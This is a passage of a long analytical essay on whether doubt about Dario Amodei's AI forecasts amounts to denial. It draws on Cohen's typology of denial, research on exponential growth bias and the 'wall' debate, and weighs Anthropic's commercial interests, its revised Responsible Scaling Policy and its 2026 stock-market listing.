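The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied why people who know about atrocities so often behave as if they didn't. In *States of Denial*, Cohen (2001) classifies denials by what the person is denying. In literal denial, the person rejects the fact, for example by saying there was no massacre. In interpretive denial, the person accepts that something happened but gives it a different meaning, as when officials call a forced expulsion a "transfer of populations". In implicatory denial, the person accepts the fact and its usual meaning but denies what follows from it, usually a duty to act.

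The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could provoke all three kinds of denial. Someone who still insisted there was no valid proof after independent mathematicians had run the checkers would be in literal denial. Someone who accepted the proof but called it "just autocomplete" would be in interpretive denial. A university dean who expected AI to do most of her graduates' future work, but didn't change what she taught them, might be in implicatory denial.

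"Trick of the light" is closest to interpretive denial, because the people on Amodei's beach agree that they can see something but disagree about what it is. The other examples he gave Kamath at the end of the interview, in The Singju Post's transcript, are more varied. "Oh, that can't happen" is literal denial. "I'm sure people are on that" is almost the same as "Someone else will deal with it", one of Cohen's examples of implicatory denial.

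Cohen adds that a denial can be true and that people can make it in good faith. He also points out the paradox that we can properly call a woman's "I didn't know" a denial only if we assume that she did know. That condition is hard to meet here. Cohen was writing about events that had already happened, so there was something to know. In February 2026 nobody knew that the country of geniuses was one to three years away, and Amodei himself called that "more like a 50/50 thing", so people couldn't be hiding that date from themselves. They could still deny existing evidence, such as a test result, or avoid looking at it, which Cohen also counts as denial.

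### Why people underestimate exponential growth

Someone might also miss the importance of a steep trend for a more innocent reason, because most people are bad at extending exponential growth in their heads.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed this in 1975 by asking people to continue growing series by intuition. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a simple formula describes the answers well. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by

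α · e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the exponent that people take into account, and α is a factor that varies from person to person. Both would equal 1 for someone with perfect intuition. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

An index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975 would reach 22,026 in 1980 if it kept growing at the same rate. A person with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would guess about 400. If the same person saw the figures on a graph and had a β of 0.04, the guess would be about 180.

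Timmers and Wagenaar then inverted the series. Population growth, for example, can appear as a fall in square miles per person. They gave falling series to 35 students in Utrecht, with 30 seconds for each problem. Among those who had to predict a value for 1980, the best quarter were about right, and the typical β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. AI progress could also be inverted, by showing people the falling amount of compute a model needs to reach an old score instead of a rising curve of ability.

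Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, call this weakness exponential growth bias, which they define as a tendency to treat exponential functions as straight lines when judging them intuitively. They found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after accounting for many other household characteristics.

*Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2007) measured how much people underestimate interest rates, using a 1983 American survey that asked them to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture and paying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments. If the instalments are $100 each, the buyer pays $200 extra, which looks like 20% interest. But the debt shrinks every month, so the true annual rate is about 35%. More than 90% of consumers underestimated the rate implied by such payments. The most biased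 households paid three to four percentage points more for loans from lightly regulated lenders. They did not pay significantly more to banks, which regulators watched more closely to make sure they disclosed the rate.

COVID-19 provided a test with higher stakes. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. In one, participants estimated the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their average answers formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%, conservatives more so than liberals.

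In another study, Lammers and colleagues reminded half the participants that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Those participants gave more accurate estimates and supported social distancing more. In the last study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Some had to do this in five three-day steps. Their final figures were 173% higher than those of people who estimated the number directly, and they too supported restrictions more.

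These results suggest that some of the public's calm about AI could come from bad arithmetic, which a few sentences might correct. They don't show that Amodei's critics are making this mistake. Timmers and Wagenaar asked their students what would happen "if nothing will stop this decreasing trend", and Lammers and colleagues supplied the doubling time, so participants in both cases were given the growth rate. An economist or engineer who disagrees with Amodei usually understands repeated doubling but doubts that it will continue.

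That doubt can be sensible. Doubling every three days for 15 days means a 32-fold increase, but confirmed American cases rose only about sixfold, from about 85,000 on 26 March to about 500,000 on 10 April, as people stayed at home and the spread slowed. Someone who calculated the doubling correctly would have predicted far too many cases. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most real growth has some limit, so a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, may suit the long run better.

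The early part of the curve shows little sign of the limit. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, at first doubles every year, and can never exceed 1,000. After five years it is 31, where pure doubling would give 32. After ten years it is 506 instead of 1,024, and after 15 it is 970 instead of 32,768. On the forum LessWrong, in *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, one commenter calls a growth model inadequate if it has no end, and another replies that a forecaster can stop the chart at the last date they want to predict. The reply works if the forecaster has a reason to think the limit lies beyond that date. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether forecasters have such a reason.

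Amodei, like his doubters, has predicted that a rapid trend would slow. He expected Anthropic's tenfold revenue growth to "bend somewhat" in 2026. It had not done so by September, but that does not show he was in denial about his own company's sales.

Knowing about the bias also doesn't necessarily protect people from it. In an experiment described in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of participants in one group and 91% in another thought that other people would underestimate the number of cases, but they still showed the bias themselves. Researchers make mistakes too. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls one of the field's most influential studies "seriously flawed". Later experiments have found the same general pattern, so the bias is probably real, but its exact size in any one study is less reliable.

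### A bus driver, an economist, a minister and a critic

Imagine four people who hear Amodei's remark on the radio.

The bus driver has never followed AI. He once used a chatbot to write a letter to his landlord, and it did the job. He isn't explaining away what the models can do, because he hasn't paid attention to them. The same was true of the people who walked out to see the exposed seabed when the sea drew back from many beaches before the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. They didn't know what it meant. On one beach in Phuket, a ten-year-old English girl, Tilly Smith, recognised the signs from a recent geography lesson, and the adults she warned cleared the beach in time. The bus driver also lacks information. It would be different if someone gave it to him and he refused to think about it.

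The economist has read the test results and accepts them all. She agrees with Amodei that the effects will be large, but expects contracts, regulation and the need for human checking to spread them over decades. She may be badly wrong, but she can say what she expects to happen to employment and output, and other people can check. Expecting delay is not in itself denial, since Amodei also thinks diffusion takes time.

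The minister agrees with Amodei in private. He thinks AI will do most office work by 2030 and has talked his daughter out of studying accountancy, but he hasn't asked his department for a plan. Cohen would allow him the defence that there is nothing useful to do, and Amodei conceded in June that even willing governments would have struggled to design the right rules. But the minister could have ordered better statistics on job losses, which would be cheap and useful even if the forecast is wrong. He hasn't, so implicatory denial is a fair description. He also best fits Amodei's complaint about governments, though "trick of the light" is wrong about him because he has never doubted that the tsunami is real.

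The critic has said for years that machines don't really think. In 2022 his test was an hour of intelligent conversation. When models passed it, he asked them to pass a professional exam, and then to produce an original proof. Now he wants a robot that can cook in a stranger's kitchen. Each time a model passes, he says the old test never measured intelligence.

A critic who changes the test after a model passes it fits Amodei's remark best, but changing the test doesn't prove the charge of denial. Sometimes a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. Calculators beat everyone at arithmetic without being intelligent, and METR replaces its own tasks when they become too easy for models. The charge depends on whether the critic becomes any less confident when a model passes.

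Suppose he starts with a 10% chance that human-level AI is near, so the odds are 1 to 9. He also thinks a model is four times as likely to pass his test if human-level AI is near as it would be otherwise. When a model passes, the odds should become 4 to 9, or about 31%. After a pass on a second such test they should be 16 to 9, or 64%, and after a third, 64 to 9, or 88%. Real tests overlap, so the later ones should count for less. But if he is still at 10% after all three, either he never regarded the tests as evidence or he is ignoring the results. "Trick of the light" fits him if he is ignoring the results, but it doesn't fit the other three.

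### An accusation that can't lose

The main objection to Amodei's remark is that it lets him dismiss any reply. He can say that a doubter without an argument hasn't recognised what is coming, and that a doubter with one is "coming up with explanations", however good the argument is. The philosopher Karl Popper complained about the same habit among the Marxists and psychoanalysts he met as a young man in Vienna, who attributed disbelief to class interest or repression. Because their theories already explained why people would disagree, nothing a critic said could count against them.

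Explaining why people believe something doesn't show whether it is true. A critic could reject every forecast because he dreads losing his job to AI, and the forecasts could still be wrong.

A defender of Amodei can reply that denial is testable if doubters write down in advance what evidence would change their minds, roughly how much, and by when. Someone who said an original proof would impress them, and is impressed when it comes, was doubting for reasons, while someone who raises a new objection on the day of the announcement needs to explain why they did not raise it earlier. Refusing to name any evidence is also a bad sign, though a careful person may refuse because the question is vague.

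Even this test wouldn't reveal a person's motive. Denial here means rejecting a prospect because it is unwelcome, but people cling to opinions out of pride or habit as well as fear. The test would still separate people who respond to evidence from people who don't, among believers as well as skeptics, and Amodei doesn't make that distinction in his remark.

### "Hitting a wall"

The talk in 2024 and 2025 of AI progress hitting a wall is a good test of whether disagreement counts as denial. In November 2024 several news organisations reported that new models at the leading companies were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall". Many people found GPT-4.5 and GPT-5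 disappointing when OpenAI released them in 2025.

"Wall" could mean very different things. If it meant that pre-training was yielding less than before, the claim of a wall was correct for OpenAI until February 2026, as the company's loss record shows. Someone who believed in such a wall in 2024 and stopped believing in it after seeing that record in November 2026 was following the evidence throughout.

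If the skeptical claim meant that AI models in general would stop improving, it failed almost at once. OpenAI announced the far more capable o3 in December 2024, and by the autumn of 2026 no one could reasonably defend this version. If it meant that language models would never match people without some new idea, the question is still open, because models have not yet matched people at everything.

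Someone who said in 2025 that he had only ever meant pre-training was correct if his 2024 prediction was about pre-training, but he was changing the test after the result if he had predicted a general stall. Only what he wrote in 2024 can settle which it was, and much of the commentary was too vague to settle it.

A few people left a record that helps show whether they were in denial. Sutskever said in a December 2024 talk that pre-training as we know it would end, but he also looked ahead to superintelligence, so his belief in a plateau didn't come from reluctance to face powerful AI. Gary Marcus, whose 2022 essay made the phrase about a wall famous, published a list of tests that same year for AI to pass by 2029. He has been wrong about a good deal since, but he gave his opponents a way to prove him wrong, which people in denial tend to avoid doing.

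Amodei's own record under this test is mixed. In his favour, he told Patel that he could be wrong about tasks whose results a program can't verify. He also made a prediction that can be checked early, that AI will handle coding from end to end within one or two years, which means by February 2028.

But he hasn't said how far his 90% would fall if they missed it. Without such checkpoints, his main forecast is very hard to discredit. A constant yearly chance that reaches 90% after ten years still leaves a 32% chance that nothing has arrived after five, so he could say in 2031 that he had always allowed for this. He has already pushed back his earliest date for powerful AI by about a year. He also said that his prediction about AI writing 90% of code had come true "at least at some places", which adjusts the test after the result was in, as the critic does, though on a small scale.

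He has been quick to revise his views when progress was faster than he expected. His response to a long run of disappointing models would be more informative, but there hasn't been one in 2026.

### The tsunami and the car

The tsunami image makes doubt look more foolish than it is. Once a tsunami is visible it will arrive, because the water is already moving and nothing has to keep pushing it. AI progress depends on new chips, money and ideas every year, and a person can reasonably doubt that these will keep coming.

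A tsunami on the horizon also leaves no time to do anything but run uphill. For an adult standing on a beach, the horizon is about five kilometres away, and in water 20 metres deep a tsunami covers that distance in about six minutes. Yet Amodei went straight on to complain that governments hadn't acted. The actions he had in mind, such as testing and disclosure laws, take years, so they suit a slower kind of danger.

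The largest difference between AI and a tsunami is that people build AI. Landymore pointed out that if a tsunami is coming, Anthropic "has a major hand in it", and argued that dire predictions from AI executives encourage fatalism by making the technology's advance seem inevitable. This is a fair criticism of the metaphor but less fair to Amodei, who spent much of the interview arguing for regulation.

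Later in the same conversation, Kamath asked Amodei whether he wasn't like a rich man who says capitalism is bad. Amodei answered that "we're steering this car towards a good place", with trees and potholes to avoid, and might occasionally need to slow down. This is a much better image than the tsunami because the people in the car can steer and brake, rather than being bystanders on a beach.

Doubt also means something different in the car. A passenger who says the tree is further off than the driver thinks may be mistaken, but that is a normal thing to discuss, and the driver would be rude to call it denial. The passenger might also ask who chose the road and why only a few people get to drive. Amodei skips that question when he says "we", although he had told Kamath earlier that he was uncomfortable with how much power was ending up with a few companies, "almost by accident".

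Comparing AI to a car is too simple in one respect, because several companies are driving and each is afraid of being overtaken. Amodei recalled that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and held it back to avoid starting a race. Another company released its model anyway, and he thought the world had "probably gained a few months". One company slowing down alone doesn't achieve much, but it has more effect than anyone could have on a tsunami. His September plan, in which companies and then governments would agree to limit the pace of development, makes sense only if people can control that pace.

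## Amodei's commercial interest in the claim

Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies in that race, which earns more if people believe his forecast. Customers have a reason to sign contracts now if they expect models to match professional staff soon, and investors who expect the same have a reason to pay more for Anthropic's shares. Kamath challenged Amodei about his motives four times during the interview.

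### Humility as a strategy

Kamath first asked whether Amodei's humble tone and talk of the larger good were "par for the course" for a profit-seeking company. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to make few promises and keep them. He pointed out that it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, ultimately appoints most of the board. He added that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest" and asked people to look at what companies do, not what they say.

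The trust is a weaker check than this suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that a special share lets the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Simple greed doesn't explain Amodei's warnings very well either. Angelo notes that Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But the pledge leaves them in control of the company, and a founder who sincerely believes his company should lead the field has as much reason to want it to grow as a greedy founder does.

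### Rules that protect incumbents

Kamath then suggested that regulation prompted by Amodei's warnings would make it harder for newcomers to compete with Anthropic. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies bend rules to their own advantage. Amodei disagreed completely. He said SB 53, California's transparency law, exempted every company with revenue under $500 million and applied only to Anthropic and three or four others.

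He was nearly right, since the law's main duties apply only above that figure. But the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), still requires a smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a short report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That much training costs roughly $140 million if a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Few small companies will spend that much, though a well-funded start-up could.

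Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, writes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. Anthropic could also benefit in a subtler way. California's legislators wrote into the law that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all consistently. A law that makes every large company do what Anthropic already does costs Anthropic little and its laxer rivals more. That would give Anthropic an advantage over other large companies, but not over the newcomers Kamath had in mind.

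Two prominent critics had alleged regulatory capture in 2025. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, accused Amodei of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Nvidia replied that lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe and less democratic. In October, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation. Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

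Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's role, at least in California. Anthropic supported SB 53, but an analysis for the California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Sacks's charge has more force against Amodei's proposals of June 2026, which would let the government block models that failed its tests. If testing costs about the same for every model, the smallest company that has to pay for it bears the greatest burden.

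### "Judge us by our actions"

Kamath's third challenge was friendlier. He had heard Amodei and Hassabis talk in person at Davos about keeping change from coming too quickly, and he thought such talk made people trust them less, because nobody on social media believes that anyone wants to do good. He advised Amodei to admit openly that Anthropic has shareholders and seeks a profit. Amodei again asked people to judge the company by its actions, and gave three examples.

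Amodei said that holding back an early version of Claude in 2022 had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, and that the decision was "well documented". The documentation comes largely from Anthropic. *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay the company published in March 2023, says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic was much smaller then, so it is very unlikely to have invented the story to impress stock-market investors. The delay is fairly well established, but outsiders have only the company's word for the motive. The sacrifice also looks larger now than it could have then, because ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI.

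Another example was chip policy, on which Amodei said Anthropic had made some of its suppliers "very angry". Nvidia's statements confirm that it was angry. But the export controls that Anthropic supports also keep advanced chips from its Chinese competitors, so its position isn't purely a sacrifice. The quarrel also didn't end Nvidia's relationship with Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia was one of the cornerstone investors in Anthropic's share sale, along with Google and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

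His best example was Anthropic's disagreement with the American government, which became much more expensive after the interview. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. The $200 million contract was only about 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue rate at the start of the year. But the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its other business too, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic was evidently willing to lose money over a principle, but that principle concerned the military's use of AI rather than how soon human-level AI would arrive.

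Finally, Kamath compared Amodei to rich people who call capitalism bad but keep accumulating wealth. Amodei replied that he didn't think AI was bad, and that a better comparison would be a rich person who calls capitalism a force for good but wants society to deal with pollution and inequality. His reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but Kamath had also asked, in effect, what Amodei would give up. One could ask a rich person who favours higher taxes whether he would pay more before everyone else has to. The equivalent question for Anthropic is whether it would hold back a dangerous model while its competitors went ahead.

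### The safety policy of 24 February

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February, the day the interview came out. The original policy, from September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

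Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary, but only when it has a clear lead over every competitor or strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risks. The promise doesn't cover a close race against at least one careless company, which is the case most people worry about.

Anthropic's main reason is that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, that the political climate was against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. It had hoped that by the time models became so capable, "the world would clearly see the dangers". Amodei expressed the same disappointment to Kamath.

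Landymore accused Anthropic of "feigning concern" and abandoning a central safety pledge, and pointed out that it abandoned the pledge under pressure from the Pentagon. But the dispute was about how a customer could use Claude, which Anthropic covers in a separate usage policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

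Williams and Freund are more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. They note that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The existing protections stayed in place, and the company took on new duties, including a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund prefer this to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. But they say that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding, and that it still mostly assesses itself. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

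As chief executive, Amodei is one of the two people who propose changes to the policy, so he almost certainly knew about the rewrite when he told Kamath that Anthropic tries to keep its promises. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published its reasons for the change. Still, the change weakens his appeal to actions, because Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise before having to keep it.

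### What the forecast is worth

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion on 28 May, when it raised $65 billion and overtook OpenAI (Quartz, 2026). It filed publicly for a stock-market listing on 26 October. In November it set a price range that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion some people had suggested weeks earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. After the first day of trading on 19 November, the company was worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). The shares closed at $97, above the $70–78 range, so the $1.4 trillion and $1.3 trillion valuations must count shares differently.

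Sales growth still accounts for most of the rise in valuation. The valuation was 27 times annual revenue in February, 21 times in May and, using September's revenue, 20 times in November. Investors were therefore paying slightly less for each dollar of sales than before Amodei's warnings became more urgent.

Even so, investors who pay 20 times revenue expect a great deal of growth. If a mature company is worth five times its revenue, Anthropic would need to sell $260 billion a year, four times its September rate, to justify its present price. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan, and puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic thus appears to be relying on the rapid progress Amodei forecasts to pay its bills.

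### Does danger sell?

Predicting powerful AI could help Anthropic's sales. Warning that it will be dangerous might help indirectly, since people tend to assume that a dangerous machine is a capable one. Such warnings might also attract researchers who want to work on safety and cautious customers such as banks. The fatalism that Landymore complains of might discourage resistance too. But warnings can also frighten customers and annoy officials, and Amodei said they were "not an effective marketing strategy".

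The behaviour of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is evidence against the charge that Amodei warns about AI for commercial gain. Huang also profited from enthusiasm about AI, yet he attacked Amodei's warnings instead of repeating them. If fear of AI helped sell chips, Nvidia would have had good reason to spread it. Anthropic may still have a commercial motive, because it competes on a reputation for caution, which is worth less to Nvidia.

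Anthropic's prospectus for investors is another test. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that it warns "no single insurer" may be able to cover a catastrophe. But companies can be sued for leaving out a serious risk, so their lawyers include almost everything, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 94 pages of risks. What the prospectus emphasizes is therefore more informative than which risks it lists. Mowshowitz finds that it plays down both the danger and the costs Anthropic would accept for safety, and makes Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. That is strange if warnings of danger raise the share price, but it also means that Anthropic adjusts its tone to its audience.

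A company that exaggerates AI's power for profit should sound more excited in public than in private. In August, Anthropic was instead more guarded in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. But a doubling of research speed would have crossed a warning threshold in its own safety policy, so it had a reason to claim less than that.

Amodei's earlier statements are also useful evidence, since he had less to gain commercially when he made them. His worry about AI's dangers predates Anthropic, as he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. His confidence in scaling also predates the company, though by 2019 he was at OpenAI, which needed money for larger models too.

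To measure directly how Amodei's warnings affect sales, researchers could show two groups of corporate buyers the same product and the same forecast of its abilities, add the warnings for one group, and compare what each group would pay. If the group that saw the warnings would pay more, the warnings would be good marketing whatever he intended. The result would not show whether he was sincere, since an honest warning can also be profitable.

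### Believers without a stake and doubters with one

A commercial interest in a claim makes the claim weaker evidence, but doesn't make it false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that human-level AI is near. A chief executive in Amodei's position might be 95% likely to say so if it were near and 80% likely if it weren't. Hearing him say it should then raise the listener's estimate to only about 34%. It should not lower the estimate, though people who respond to a forecast by pointing out who profits from it tend to assume it should. Frazier sensibly advises policymakers to consider Amodei's views with "healthy skepticism" because Amodei has "skin in the game".

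The listener then needs evidence from people with less to gain. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expects AI research to be automated even sooner than Amodei's forecast requires. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and said then that AI might surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years. Neither needs to sell Claude, but they are not entirely independent, since both formed many of their views inside AI companies and a forecaster can gain attention from an alarming date.

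Some people with a large stake in AI expect human-level AI to take longer than Amodei does. They include Hassabis, who runs one of Anthropic's main competitors, and Erdil, who works for him. If commercial interest determined forecasts, theirs should be closer to Amodei's. Sceptics can have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book that argues for slow change, though their stake in it is tiny compared with a stake in a trillion-dollar company.

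These few well-known individuals aren't a random sample, so they can't show how much money distorts forecasts in general. Past predictions are a better guide, and in Todd's comparison the predictions by heads of AI companies were only somewhat too early. A listener can allow for an error of that size in Amodei's dates without judging his motives.
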